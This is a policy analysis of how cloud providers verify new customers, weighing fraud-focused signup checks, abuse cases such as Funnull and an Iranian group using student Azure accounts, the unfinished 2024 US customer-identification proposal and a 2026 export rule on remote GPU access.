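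Harrow Lane's age isn't much of a warning sign either. Honest startups often need servers in their first two weeks, when they have no credit history. A provider that refused every new company would risk losing future large customers.

The company's own records show that a foreign company holds the shares, so a good first question is who owns that foreign company and which document shows it. Asking "Who is your beneficial owner?" is less useful, because Joanne could name herself and produce a genuine passport. A true answer to the first question would identify the second holding company, and asking the same question about that company would identify the man.

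Joanne may say she doesn't know. That is a useful answer, because the only director of a two-week-old company ought to know who set it up. She may also send forged papers, which the provider might catch by checking with the foreign register or the firm that formed the holding company.

If Joanne held the shares in her own name and had secretly agreed to follow the man's orders, the ownership papers would name only her. To find him, the provider would have to ask who supplied the company's money and who decides how it uses the servers. The answers are harder to check, and a cloud provider would rarely have a reason to ask a customer who pays on time.

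### The price of a proper review

Harrow Lane could finish a self-service signup in about 15 minutes, and the automated checks might cost the provider a dollar or two. According to Findley and colleagues, a bank that follows the international rules needs proof that the company exists, its articles of incorporation, its registered address, and either an authenticated copy of the owner's photo ID or a visit in person. With two foreign holding companies between the company and its owner, the bank also needs papers for each of them. Collecting all this usually takes days or weeks, most of it spent waiting for the customer.

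If the review takes an analyst four hours at $50 an hour, it costs $200, as much as the credit in Azure's free offer. A provider with 10,000 new business accounts a month would spend $2 million reviewing them all, but $40,000 reviewing only the 2% that asked for large quotas or invoiced billing. These figures are invented, but a similar difference in cost would explain why a provider would keep such reviews for customers who want something valuable.

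Shell companies cost a few hundred to a few thousand dollars each, according to Findley and colleagues, so people are unlikely to buy them in bulk to collect $200 credits. As with phone numbers and forged documents, the price matters much less to someone who wants one large account.

For large accounts, providers could time ownership checks the way the new US rules for banks do. They could identify a company's owner once, before granting the first large quota, and check again only if the shareholders change or new facts cast doubt on the earlier finding. A company that opens 40 more accounts under the same management account wouldn't have to resubmit its documents for each one.

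## Why providers tune the checks to payment fraud

A provider that spends $200 finding out who owns a company recovers the cost only if the review prevents at least $200 of losses. The same reasoning applies to every signup check and explains much of what providers do and don't check. Providers lose money when customers don't pay, but usually lose nothing when a customer pays on time and uses the servers to attack somebody else.

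### Where to set the cut-off

Suppose a provider's fraud score gives the chance *p* that a new customer is an abuser who won't pay. Approving an abuser costs the provider *L*, and approving a good customer earns it *V*, the profit it expects from that customer. It should approve the signup when the expected loss is smaller than the expected gain:

*pL* < (1 − *p*)*V*

Rearranging this gives the highest risk the provider should accept:

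*p* < *V* / (*V* + *L*)

*L* includes more than the unpaid bill. leaf.cloud also counts electricity and the staff time it spends on people who never pay. Stripe argues that the greater harm from trial abuse is bad data, because fake customers distort a company's figures on how many trials lead to sales.

If *V* is $100 and *L* is $300, the cut-off is 100/400, or 25%. The table applies these invented values to 10,000 signups that the provider has sorted by score. Of these signups, 500 are abusive.

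| Chance of abuse | Signups | Good customers | Abusers | Provider's gain from approving the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8,000 | 7,920 | 80 | $768,000 |
| 5% | 1,200 | 1,140 | 60 | $96,000 |
| 20% | 400 | 320 | 80 | $8,000 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 100 | −$20,000 |
| 90% | 200 | 20 | 180 | −$52,000 |

The provider gains the most, $872,000 in total, by approving everyone in the top three rows. It knowingly lets in 220 abusers, who cost it $66,000, and turns away 120 good customers.

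With a stricter cut-off of 10%, the provider would also refuse the 20% group. That would save $24,000 in losses but give up $32,000 from 320 good customers. A cut-off of 2% would save another $18,000 but give up another $114,000, because the provider would turn away 19 good customers for every abuser it stopped. A fraud team judged only on losses would prefer the 2% cut-off, but the company would be $104,000 worse off than at 25%.

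Limits on new accounts reduce *L*, so a provider with low quotas can make signup easier. If quotas cut the loss from an abuser to $50, the cut-off rises to 67%, and even the 50% group becomes worth approving.

The provider can also ask for more evidence instead of refusing. Suppose a document check stops three-quarters of abusers but drives away 5% of good customers. In the 20% group, it would raise the provider's gain from $8,000 to $24,400, before the cost of the check. In the 1% group, it would lower the gain by $21,600, because that group has so few abusers to stop. The provider therefore gains more by asking only flagged customers for documents, as AWS and Google generally do.

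### Harm to other people

*L* includes only the provider's own losses. IT Brew's *Moroccan hacking group takes advantage of free trials or student accounts* (2024) describes Atlas Lion, a gift-card fraud group that uses free cloud accounts and sometimes poses as a charity to get discounted services. The group stole up to $100,000 a day from some companies. A provider that gave it a $200 trial credit would have lost at most $200 of computing.

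Scams can be as costly for individuals. US Treasury's *Treasury Takes Action Against Major Cyber Scam Facilitator* covers Funnull, a company that supplied servers to investment scammers, and puts the average reported loss at over $150,000 per victim. If one abusive account in 75 led to one loss of that size, the average harm to third parties, *H*, would be $2,000 per abusive account. Counting that harm would lower the cut-off:

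*V* / (*V* + *L* + *H*) = 100 / 2,400 = 4.2%

Only the 1% group would then be worth approving. By using 25% instead, the provider earns an extra $104,000 and lets in 140 more abusers, who do an expected $280,000 of harm to other people.

*V* is also incomplete, because it counts what a good customer is worth to the provider but not what the account is worth to the customer. The stricter cut-off would turn away 1,460 more good customers. If refusal cost each of them more than about $120, the stricter cut-off would do more harm than good overall. A customer who can sign up with a competitor in 15 minutes loses much less than that, but if every provider used the stricter cut-off, she might be unable to get an account anywhere.

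### When the hostile customer pays

The man who hides behind Joanne Pike pays his bills. Let *h* be the chance that a paying customer is hostile. The provider earns *V* from an honest customer and *V* from a hostile one, so its expected gain is:

(1 − *h*)*V* + *hV* = *V*

The chance *h* that the customer is hostile cancels out, so a provider that follows this rule has no reason to estimate it, let alone spend $200 doing so. The provider may even prefer a hostile customer who rents $10,000 of GPUs a month to a harmless one who hosts a website of photographs, because the hostile customer is worth far more to it.

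A stricter cut-off wouldn't help, because Joanne's score would put her in the 1% group and the provider would approve her at a cut-off of 25%, 4.2% or 2%. So if providers had to pay for third-party harm, they would have a reason to look for the man, but they would need different evidence to find him, such as who owns the company and what it wants the servers for.

### Too few examples to learn from

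Fraud models are trained on past accounts that turned out well or badly. A provider that bills monthly learns about an unpaid bill within weeks and about most chargebacks within a few months. Fraud is also common enough to supply many examples. Stripe reports that fraudulent identities made up 2.5% of account verifications worldwide in 2024, more than double the 2021 rate. New examples keep arriving, too. ITPro's *Microsoft just disrupted a cyber crime group behind 750 million fraudulent accounts* points out that criminals need more and more fake accounts as companies get better at closing them.

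Confirmed espionage is much rarer than other abuse. Suppose a provider gets 10 million signups a year. If 5% are abusive, it has 500,000 examples of abuse. If investigators link 50 of those to foreign intelligence services, that is one in every 200,000 signups.

At that rate, even an excellent detector would flag far more honest customers than spies. If it caught 90% of the spies and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, it would find 45 spies and flag about 100,000 honest customers, or roughly 2,200 for each spy. Reviewing them all at $200 each would cost $20 million. Fifty examples also wouldn't be enough to build such a detector, especially if most of them came from two or three groups, because the model would probably learn only those groups' habits.

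The examples are also unreliable. Some hostile customers go undiscovered, so the provider's records list them as good ones. A model trained on those records will rate people like Joanne as trustworthy. When an intelligence agency finds a hostile account, it may prefer to watch it quietly, in which case the provider never learns that the account is hostile.

Human investigators are less affected by this problem because they need only one good lead, such as a piece of malware or a known server, and can follow its connections. But that lead usually comes from something the account has done, so they get it only after signup.

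### Funnull's rented addresses

Funnull called itself a content delivery network, a business that speeds up websites by serving them from computers near their visitors. According to the Treasury, it bought internet addresses in bulk from large cloud companies and sold them to criminals, who used them for scam websites. The Treasury sanctioned Funnull in May 2025 and linked it to most of the cryptocurrency investment scam sites reported to the FBI.

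In *Infrastructure Laundering*, Silent Push, a security company that tracked the network, counted more than 1,200 IP addresses that Funnull had rented from Amazon and nearly 200 from Microsoft. The providers took most of them down within a few weeks. Funnull had been renting from Microsoft since at least 2021.

It is unclear which signup checks these accounts passed. Amazon wouldn't say whether Funnull used stolen cards, hijacked accounts or something else, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Amazon said that Funnull used fraudulent methods to get servers "for which it never actually pays", and that AWS lost money as a result. Amazon also said it was suspending the accounts before it saw Silent Push's draft. Microsoft told Krebs that it enforces its acceptable use policies and encourages people to report abuse.

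Amazon was answering a suggestion that it profits from such abuse, so it had a reason to stress its losses. If Amazon's account is right, though, Funnull kept coming back without paying, even though payment checks should catch that kind of customer.

The amounts at stake may help explain why providers tune the checks to payment fraud. At an illustrative $100 in unpaid use per address, Funnull's 1,200 Amazon addresses would have cost Amazon $120,000. US victims reported losing over $200 million to Funnull's scam sites, though only some of those sites ran on Amazon. On these numbers, Amazon had a far weaker motive to stop Funnull than the victims had.

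Silent Push suggests two ways providers could have detected the network. The accounts may have shared payment methods or contact details, which only the providers could see. Funnull also routed its traffic through a few of its own domain names, so a provider watching for them could have spotted newly rented addresses. Checking identity documents would probably have helped less, because Silent Push describes "IP mules" who open or acquire accounts without revealing whom they are acting for, and a mule can show a genuine passport.

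The sanctions didn't end the practice. Silent Push's *Post-Sanction Persistence* (2026) found that the wider criminal network was still getting accounts at Amazon, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft. Some Amazon addresses now lasted only about a month, while one in 2025 had lasted seven months. Silent Push sells tools for this kind of tracking, so it has an interest in presenting the problem as large and traceable.

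The network had also launched new front companies. One of them, Bole CDN, claimed to have served 10,000 clients since 2015, but its domain dated from March 2025. If a company like that applied for a business account, the provider could find the discrepancy with a simple check of the domain's age.

### Student subscriptions and an Iranian group

In 2024, Microsoft reported that an Iranian state group had used Azure servers between April and July to send commands to Tickler, malware it had planted on victims' computers. Microsoft calls the group Peach Sandstorm and believes it works for Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The group's targets included satellite companies, oil and gas firms, and government bodies in the US and the United Arab Emirates.

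The group got its servers in two ways. It opened new Azure accounts with Outlook email addresses and added Azure for Students subscriptions, which are free and don't require a card. It also broke into existing accounts at educational organizations by trying common passwords on many users, then created subscriptions from those accounts.

When someone signs up for the student offer, Microsoft mainly checks whether the applicant is a student. It doesn't explain how the accounts with Outlook addresses passed this check. The hijacked accounts belonged to real people at real institutions, so a passport check at signup would have verified the victim. Microsoft has also described large campaigns that took over pay-as-you-go accounts that had weak passwords and no second login step.

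Microsoft said it continuously monitors Azure for breaches of its terms, and that it had notified the affected organizations and disrupted the fraudulent accounts. Its description of the campaign follows the malware to the servers that controlled it, so threat intelligence, rather than signup checks, seems to have exposed the group. Some warning signs were visible earlier, as several of the group's Azure web addresses were nearly identical and others referred to satellites. A second login step would have made the hijacked accounts harder to take over.

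A free subscription never produces an unpaid bill, so a model trained only on payment records would have had no evidence that anything was wrong. Microsoft also presumably lost little beyond a few student credits and some staff time.

### Restricted chips by the hour

The best-documented hostile customers in the first two cases paid little or nothing. Examples of restricted customers who pay are harder to find, partly because they give nobody a reason to complain. The closest examples come from an August 2024 Reuters review of Chinese tender documents.

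The US restricts exports of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips to China. Reuters' *List of Chinese entities who have turned to the cloud* includes Shenzhen University, which spent 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, on an AWS account with access to both. The university bought the access through the company Yunda Technology, according to Verdict. At AWS's list prices at the time, that was enough to rent roughly ten A100s for a month.

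This didn't break US rules, because nobody had exported a chip. AWS said it complied with all applicable US laws, including trade laws, and the Taipei Times (2024) notes that the Chinese organizations got access through intermediaries rather than directly from AWS. The documents don't specify the university's project, so "hostile" would be too strong a description of the university. The case is useful because the university paid to rent something it couldn't freely buy.

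The tender documents don't show which checks the account passed. If AWS dealt with the intermediary, a payment check would have confirmed that the intermediary could pay, and a full identity check would have returned its true name. To find the university, AWS would then have had to ask who the end user was and get an honest answer, or search public tenders, as Reuters did.

A Chinese chip-design centre on the same list spent 600,000 yuan on an overseas AWS account to access Claude 3. Anthropic said it doesn't allow users in China, but the centre's payment was as valid as any other customer's.

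Checking names against a list at signup may also miss customers who are listed later. In March 2024, an institute of the University of Science and Technology of China sought to rent 500 servers with eight A100 chips each, or 4,000 chips in total. In May, the US added the university to its Entity List of organizations that need a licence to receive American technology, partly because of quantum research that could help China's military. A provider that checked the university itself against the list in March would not have found it. According to Voice of America, Reuters couldn't identify the cloud provider, so this isn't evidence that an American company missed anything.

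### Other explanations

Money is one plausible reason why providers check so little about identity, but the lack of a general legal duty matters at least as much, and the evidence for it is strong. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in 2024 that other industries already had know-your-customer requirements like those it was proposing for cloud companies. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, still listed the rule as not enacted in a copy from March 2025. Providers do carry out checks where a law requires them, as AWS does in India and Alibaba does in China.

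Providers are free to skip identity checks because no law requires them, and the payment sums explain why they skip them.

Some documents also support the explanation that providers compete to make signup quick. leaf.cloud says that businesses offer free trials because people who start using a service will probably keep it, so the barrier should be as low as possible. AWS has dropped the card requirement for most new customers. Krebs quotes the law firm Crowell & Moring, which reports a concern that US providers could lose out if only the US required identification. Nobody has published how many customers would leave because of stricter checks. The cut-off formula already includes the good customers whom a stricter check drives away, so competition is part of the payment-fraud explanation rather than an alternative to it.

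Providers may also believe that monitoring what customers do works better than asking for their names. This is an inference from statements by Amazon and Microsoft, which both emphasise monitoring. There is a good case for it, since a name check at signup doesn't stop criminals from taking over accounts later. But monitoring can come too late. Richard Hummel of the security company NETSCOUT told Krebs that attackers who have a cloud server for only an hour have "already done their damage". Monitoring would also have had trouble flagging Shenzhen University, because training a model for a restricted project uses GPUs in much the same way as training one for any other project.

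Inherited payment systems explain the checks cloud companies use better than the ones they leave out. The card networks' own documents show that the networks built authorization and address checks for shops, and Amazon was a shop before it rented out servers, so cloud companies plausibly adopted what was already there. But they have since added device fingerprints and behavioural scores that early online shops never had, so habit alone can't explain why they haven't added identity document checks.

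Privacy law is probably the weakest explanation. EU law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need, which makes it harder to justify asking every hobbyist for a passport. Yet AWS and Google ask flagged customers for documents, and the general signup steps are no stricter for Americans, whose privacy laws are mostly looser. Any claim that privacy law has affected signup much is an inference.

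### Security motives that providers do have

Providers do act against hostile customers. Microsoft sued Storm-1152, a group that sold fake accounts, because it regards such accounts as a "gateway" to phishing, identity theft and attacks that knock websites offline. Its fraud team is part of its security division, and the team's head, Kelly Bissell, previously created a group that responded to state-backed hackers. Even so, the design rule that Microsoft introduced in January 2025 is about fraud. Microsoft says the rule requires product teams to assess fraud risks and build in controls against them.

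Sanctions give providers a more direct reason to care who pays. The US Treasury can fine a company for dealing with a sanctioned person even if the company didn't know, a standard called strict liability. Sanctions also cover any company in which sanctioned people together own 50% or more, directly or indirectly. A provider that checks only the customer's name against the sanctions list could therefore break the law by serving an unlisted company.

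A possible fine puts *h* back into the calculation. Suppose serving a sanctioned customer carries a 10% chance of a $5 million fine. If one in 200,000 ordinary signups is a sanctioned customer, the expected fine per signup is $2.50, too little to justify a $200 ownership review. An unknown company that wants a thousand GPUs through a chain of intermediaries might have a 5% chance of being sanctioned. The expected fine is then $25,000, which easily justifies the cost of the review. Legal exposure therefore makes it worth investigating a few large customers but changes little about ordinary signup.

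Recent US export rules follow the same pattern. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security made strict know-your-customer checks on remote users a condition of some chip export licences. Applicants must also list remote users that are located in, or have an ultimate parent company headquartered in, any of eight places, including China and Russia.

A broader rule took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on shipping chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of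 total processing performance, a measure of chips' combined speed. That is about 2,400 A100s, so the 4,000 in the March 2024 tender would have exceeded it, while Shenzhen University's account would have been far below it.

The threshold may still affect small customers indirectly. The wording seems to apply it to the combined use of all such companies at a data centre. If so, an operator can't be sure it is below the limit without knowing every customer's ultimate parent. Morrison Foerster expects the method for calculating combined use to be one of the main issues in public comments.

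Suppliers are also adding pressure. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, reports that Nvidia has told foreign cloud providers to get at least 51% of their revenue from outside China. A provider can't calculate that share without knowing where its customers come from. Later in November, the US put the data-centre operator Megaspeed on its trade blacklist, so American companies now need a licence to sell it technology, according to Bonifacic (2026), in *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*. Losing its chip supply would hurt a company that rents out Nvidia chips far more than an unpaid bill would.

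These motives are strongest for providers with many advanced chips. The November rule gives those providers a reason to identify a customer's ultimate parent, but not its beneficial owner. Suppose a businessman in Shanghai bought Mei Tan's 80% of Kestrel Holdings in his own name. The company at the top of the chain would still have its headquarters in Singapore, so a provider could correctly record a Singaporean ultimate parent and never learn about him.

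## The dispute over a legal duty to identify cloud customers

The US government first tried to make cloud providers identify their foreign customers almost six years before it restricted remote access to chips. That attempt was much broader than the November rule and would have covered both a free trial opened by Joanne Pike in Leeds and a company renting thousands of GPUs. It seems never to have become law.

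### How signup became a security concern

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. According to the order, when investigators trace an attack to a rented American server and start the legal process to find out who rented it, the attacker often moves to another server and destroys the evidence before they get an answer. The Bureau of Industry and Security adds that foreign resellers, which rent computing from US providers and sell it on, might not record who their customers are. Even a successful legal request may then fail to identify the customer.

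The order directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring providers to verify foreign customers' identities. It also allowed the department to ban or restrict accounts from a country with many malicious users, or accounts held by a particular foreign person who repeatedly misused American servers.

Commerce consulted the industry that September. According to the bureau's summary, commenters generally supported verifying customers, but some predicted that capable attackers would get around any check. Many wanted providers to be free to check risky customers more closely than others.

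In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, on artificial intelligence, called for rules that would also require providers to make their foreign resellers verify customers, and to report foreigners who used their servers to train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. In January 2024, Commerce proposed a single rule to carry out both orders.

### What the proposal would have required

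Each provider would have had to write and follow a Customer Identification Program (CIP). It could have designed the program around its own products and risks, as long as it formed "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer". It would also have had to identify and verify the customer's beneficial owners, using the common test of a 25% stake or substantial control. For Kestrel Analytics, the provider would have had to identify and verify Mei Tan.

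The table compares the proposed minimum for foreign customers with what large providers already tend to have.

| Item | What providers already have | What would have been new |
|---|---|---|
| Email and phone | Email always, phone usually | A phone number from everyone |
| Name and address | Whatever the customer typed | Full legal name, street address and the places where she will use the service |
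| Payment | Card or bank details, except from some free users | Payment details for every account, though the proposal doesn't explain what to record when nobody pays |
| Network addresses | Visible to the provider whenever the customer connects | A record of each address used to access or manage the account, with the date and time |
| Company details | A name, and sometimes a tax number | Main place of business and the jurisdiction whose law governs the company |
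| Beneficial owners | Almost never | Their names, contact details and verified identities |
| Identity verification | Only for flagged customers, or where a law requires it | Every foreign customer |
| Changes of owner | Not in the published signup steps | Customers report new owners, and the provider rechecks its information periodically |

The items in the table's upper rows would have required fairly small changes from providers. Verifying customers' identities and finding out who owns them would have taken more work. Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for cloud, hosting and domain companies, told the Commerce Department that providers "rarely, if ever" ask who a customer's beneficial owners are.

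Providers could have verified customers' identities with documents, other methods such as database lookups, or both. Commerce dropped plans to collect national identification numbers because public feedback convinced it that checking them would be too burdensome. Providers would have had to keep their records for at least two years after the customer closed the account or last used it. This would have helped with the race described in the executive order because the records would still exist after the server was gone, although they would not have made the legal process faster.

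The proposal included trial accounts. This made sense for security, since the Iranian group that used Azure for Students needed no paid account, but it could have delayed signups where providers least want delay. Providers would normally have had to verify customers before opening their accounts. However, a provider's customer identification program also had to state the conditions, such as restricted permissions or closer monitoring, under which customers could use an account before verification was complete. A free account with tight limits might have qualified.

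Commerce also wanted each program to offer some redress to people wrongly rejected by the check. Customers can now appeal mostly through support tickets and public forums, so honest customers might have noticed this part most.

### Resellers and the way out

American resellers would have counted as providers, though they could have adopted their supplier's program instead of writing one. Foreign resellers would have needed their own programs. A provider that knew a foreign reseller hadn't fixed its failings would have had to end the relationship within 30 days. This would have mattered in cases like Shenzhen University's, where the user reached AWS through an intermediary.

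Every year, providers would have had to certify their programs to Commerce and disclose how many accounts belonged to foreign customers they hadn't verified. Violations could have led to civil or criminal penalties. The coalition puts the civil penalty at up to $250,000 per violation.

A provider could have avoided the CIP requirement by getting Commerce to approve an "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program". The program would have had to list, detect and respond to warning signs of malicious activity, with oversight from the board or senior management. Commerce would also have considered whether the provider helped law enforcement and joined an industry group for sharing data on abuse.

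In principle, this exemption accommodates providers who say they would rather monitor what customers do than collect their passports, but the coalition didn't think it worked. It objected that Commerce could revoke an exemption at any time, and that one of the suggested warning signs was suspicious identity evidence, which a provider would see only if it was already collecting such evidence. The first objection seems stronger. A provider can notice a stolen name without collecting passports, but it would hesitate to spend years building a monitoring program if it could suddenly lose the exemption.

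### The proposal's status in late 2026

The comment period closed on 29 April 2024, and Commerce appears not to have issued a final rule. President Trump has since revoked Executive Order 14110, removing the basis for the AI training reports and for much of the section on foreign resellers. The core duty to verify customers came from the 2021 order, which Trump also signed.

The November 2026 rule didn't revive the CIP proposal. The CIP would have gone into part 7 of the commerce regulations, which isn't among the ten parts that the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) amends. It is unclear whether Commerce has formally abandoned the proposal or just left it inactive. Either way, US providers don't currently have to follow a CIP when they open an account.

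### Whether identity checks would stop attackers

The most authoritative criticism came in September 2023, before the proposal, from the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), which advises the White House and draws its members from telecoms and technology companies. It concluded that the checks in the 2021 order "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse by malicious foreign actors. As the Internet Infrastructure Coalition quotes it, the committee thought the checks might do "more harm than good" because attackers would buy more stolen identities and hijacked accounts. It recommended that the government first develop best practices against abuse and only then consider identity rules.

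The committee's members had a commercial interest in the answer, but the argument fits the known cases, such as Funnull's "IP mules" and the university accounts that the Iranian group hijacked.

The finding deserves less weight than the coalition gives it, for two reasons. The committee was judging a requirement to collect national identification information, and Commerce later dropped that requirement. The committee also reported that nobody had briefed it on any rigorous study of the trade-offs between ways of telling foreign abusers from domestic ones, so "unlikely" is an informed guess. The coalition fairly uses the lack of studies to argue that Commerce hadn't made its case, but the same lack means that nobody has shown the checks to be useless.

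Supporters can argue more convincingly that identity checks help investigators than that they prevent abuse. A check that fails to keep someone out still produces evidence, even if the identity is false. If the same photograph appears on six accounts, the provider can close all six, and if a mule used her own passport, the police can ask her who paid her. With only an email address and a prepaid phone number, investigators may have nobody to question.

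The argument that checks would make attacks more expensive is weaker. If Funnull had needed a separate forged document for each of its roughly 1,200 Amazon addresses, at the $15 that OnlyFake charged, it would have spent $18,000. If only one forgery in ten had passed, the highest rate that NIST's standard allows, it would have spent $180,000. Victims of its scam sites reported losing at least $200 million, so even the higher cost would hardly have deterred Funnull. Such costs would deter miners, but providers already have their own reasons to stop them.

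The coalition also argues that rented servers give criminals no special advantage, because a criminal can buy a used laptop and connect to open Wi-Fi. That is true for someone who needs one machine for an afternoon, but not for someone who needs hundreds of addresses on a network that other companies are reluctant to block. The coalition argues more convincingly that a provider controls the servers it rents out, so it can watch for misuse in a way that nobody can with a used laptop.

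Some groups supported the duty for reasons that had little to do with foreign hackers. According to the coalition, the Motion Picture Association wanted the definition of cloud services to include web hosting and domain registration. Identifying customers would help film studios pursue pirate websites.

### The burden on honest customers

The proposal was meant to exempt Americans. The rest of the rules wouldn't have applied if a customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons, a term that covers anyone located in the United States and any company formed there. A Delaware company with a foreign owner would still have been covered.

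The coalition replied that a provider can't know who is foreign until it has checked everybody. Commerce's explanation says that providers wouldn't have to verify the identity of American customers, but its draft text exempts an account once the provider "verifies" that the customer and owners are US persons, using the same procedures as for foreigners. It also calls for reasonable diligence on anyone who claims to be American, since an attacker could otherwise have avoided the whole check by making that claim. A provider facing a $250,000 penalty would probably have followed the text rather than the explanation.

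The coalition also objected to the range of services covered. Commerce defined IaaS by the customer's ability to run software they chose, but said the definition would include content delivery networks, proxy services and the systems that look up domain names. The coalition pointed out that customers mostly can't run their own software on these services. It was especially worried about VPNs, which people under repressive governments use for privacy. Nearly all of those people would be foreign customers, so the identity checks would apply to them.

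Commerce could have fixed this by limiting the rule to virtual and dedicated servers. That would have kept most of the security benefit, since the attacks described in the executive order run on servers. The coalition wanted Commerce to withdraw the rule and asked for tighter definitions as a fallback.

It also warned that foreign customers would move to providers outside the US, which might be less secure or closer to hostile governments. The closest test is India, where AWS has verified its customers since CERT-In's directions and still does business. But CERT-In's duties apply to the Indian market generally, so AWS's competitors there should face the same burden. The American proposal would have bound only US providers and their resellers, so a European or Chinese competitor could still have opened accounts in minutes.

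### Twenty minutes or 210 days

Commerce estimated that an employee would need 20 minutes on average to identify and verify a customer and record the result, at a cost of about $39. The coalition answered with a survey in which banks reported spending 31 to 210 days and $500 to $4,500 on a single review. Both sets of figures are reasonable, but they describe different work.

The coalition's numbers come from Fenergo's *KYC in 2022*, a survey of 1,055 executives at corporate and institutional banks. Fenergo sells compliance software to banks, so it benefits if manual reviews look slow and expensive. According to Fenergo's *The Cost of KYC Compliance in Finance*, the 31 to 60 days that 40% of the banks reported was for one corporate client. Fenergo's *KYC compliance for banks* (2024) reports that 54% of the banks spent between $1,500 and $3,000 per client review, and 21% spent more.

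Most of the 31 working days must be spent waiting, because $2,250 for 31 days of labour would be only about $9 an hour. An employee more likely spends a few days on the file and the rest of the time waiting for the client to send papers. Comparing 31 days with 20 minutes therefore compares a delay with an amount of work. Comparing $39 with $2,250 is fairer, because both are costs.

Even then, the bank does more, because it must also judge the risk of a corporate client that may move large sums through many countries. Checking Joanne's trial account is much closer to an online identity check, which Internet Infrastructure Coalition members could buy from a vendor, than to a bank's review of a multinational. Checking Kestrel Analytics falls somewhere in between, and a customer with holding companies in two foreign countries might well cost as much to check as a bank client.

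Newer figures don't change this, because they also cover business clients. FF News reports Fenergo's 2024 estimates of $2,250 per medium-risk client at a corporate bank and $2,089 at a commercial bank.

The weakness of Commerce's own estimate is its range, from $270,672 to $171.7 million, which is so wide mostly because Commerce didn't know how many companies the rule would cover. The low estimate covers 25 providers, and the high one adds 1,812 telecommunications resellers, most of which Commerce thought probably didn't sell cloud services. The coalition preferred a category of hosting and data-processing companies with over 17,000 members, which is probably also too broad.

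Commerce's assumption about the number of customers is the more serious problem. It assumed that each company would have between 100 and 1,000 new accounts a year to check, which is fewer than three a day even at the upper end. Its upper estimate for the cost of the checks, $71,532,780, is the cost of 1,837 companies each checking 1,000 accounts at $38.94 per account. At that price, a provider with a million new foreign accounts would pay $38.9 million, more than half of Commerce's upper estimate for the entire industry.

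An invented provider with 100,000 new foreign accounts a year shows how the cost per check could be too high while the total was far too low:

| Type of customer | Accounts | Cost per check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, checked automatically | 90,000 | $2 | $180,000 |
| Companies run by their owners | 9,000 | $39 | $351,000 |
| Companies with foreign parents | 900 | $200 | $180,000 |
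| Complicated cases, reviewed as a bank would | 100 | $2,250 | $225,000 |
| All customers | 100,000 | $9.36 on average | $936,000 |

The average is about a quarter of Commerce's $39. The total is 24 times the $38,940 that Commerce allowed for a busy provider.

Lost customers could cost as much again. If one honest applicant in ten gave up when asked for ID, and each would have been worth $100, this provider would lose about $1 million a year. Commerce did not include lost customers among the seven kinds of compliance cost it listed.

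Small providers would have had the most difficulty complying. One of the coalition's members estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a CIP. For a company with 1,000 new foreign customers a year, that is more than $1,000 per customer in the first year, not counting the checks themselves. The estimate comes from a company that opposed the rule, and ready-made verification services should reduce the cost, but any fixed cost would still take a larger share of a small firm's revenue than of Amazon's.

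### The export rule that did take effect

The rule in force since 19 November 2026 controls chips instead of accounts. It narrows a gap left by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its export rules didn't cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that data centres could therefore give remote access to customers in places where shipping them the chips would have required a licence.

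An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide "significant" computing to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another place the rule covers. A company that a Chinese group owns through a Singaporean subsidiary therefore counts as Chinese under the rule.

In export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable and deliberate avoidance of the facts, so an operator can't protect itself by not asking. The rule also covers chips that have already arrived. According to Morrison Foerster, an operator needs a licence if it later starts serving such companies above the threshold. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopper or social media user sees next.

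The Bureau of Industry and Security also expects data centres to investigate any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries. In principle, this should uncover an owner like the Shanghai businessman, whom the headquarters test alone would miss. It is hard to predict whether operators will look that far when the licence does not depend on ownership or control.

### What 12 million units means in chips

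"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The fastest version of Nvidia's H100 performs roughly 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

H100s usually come eight to a server, so that is 95 servers. At an illustrative $2.50 per chip per hour, renting them all would cost about $1.4 million a month. A data centre with newer, faster chips would reach the threshold with fewer.

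A customer cannot get 760 H100s just by signing up with a card, because quotas on new accounts are far too low. Anyone who wants that many will negotiate a contract. One eight-chip server amounts to about 1% of the threshold. The rule covers only advanced chips, so ordinary web servers do not count toward it.

Small accounts could still matter if the threshold applies to combined use, because 96 covered companies with one eight-chip server each would exceed it. The rule also adds together "linked" data centres that share work as a single system, as much of the cloud does. Even so, an operator would need to check only the customers who rent advanced chips, a much smaller group than everyone who signs up.

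### What each rule asks of a customer with a card

The table assumes that each customer signs up through a provider's website and pays by card.

| Customer | 2024 proposal | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| A student in Ohio | The provider satisfies itself that she is a US person | Nothing |
| Joanne, for her photographs | Her details and verified identity, normally before the account opens | Nothing |
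| Ravi, for Kestrel Analytics | The company's details and verified identity, and the same for Mei Tan | Nothing for ordinary servers; the parent's headquarters if Kestrel rents advanced chips abroad |
| Harrow Lane Data, Joanne's two-week-old company | The company's details and verified identity, and the same for the man who owns it | The same as for Kestrel |
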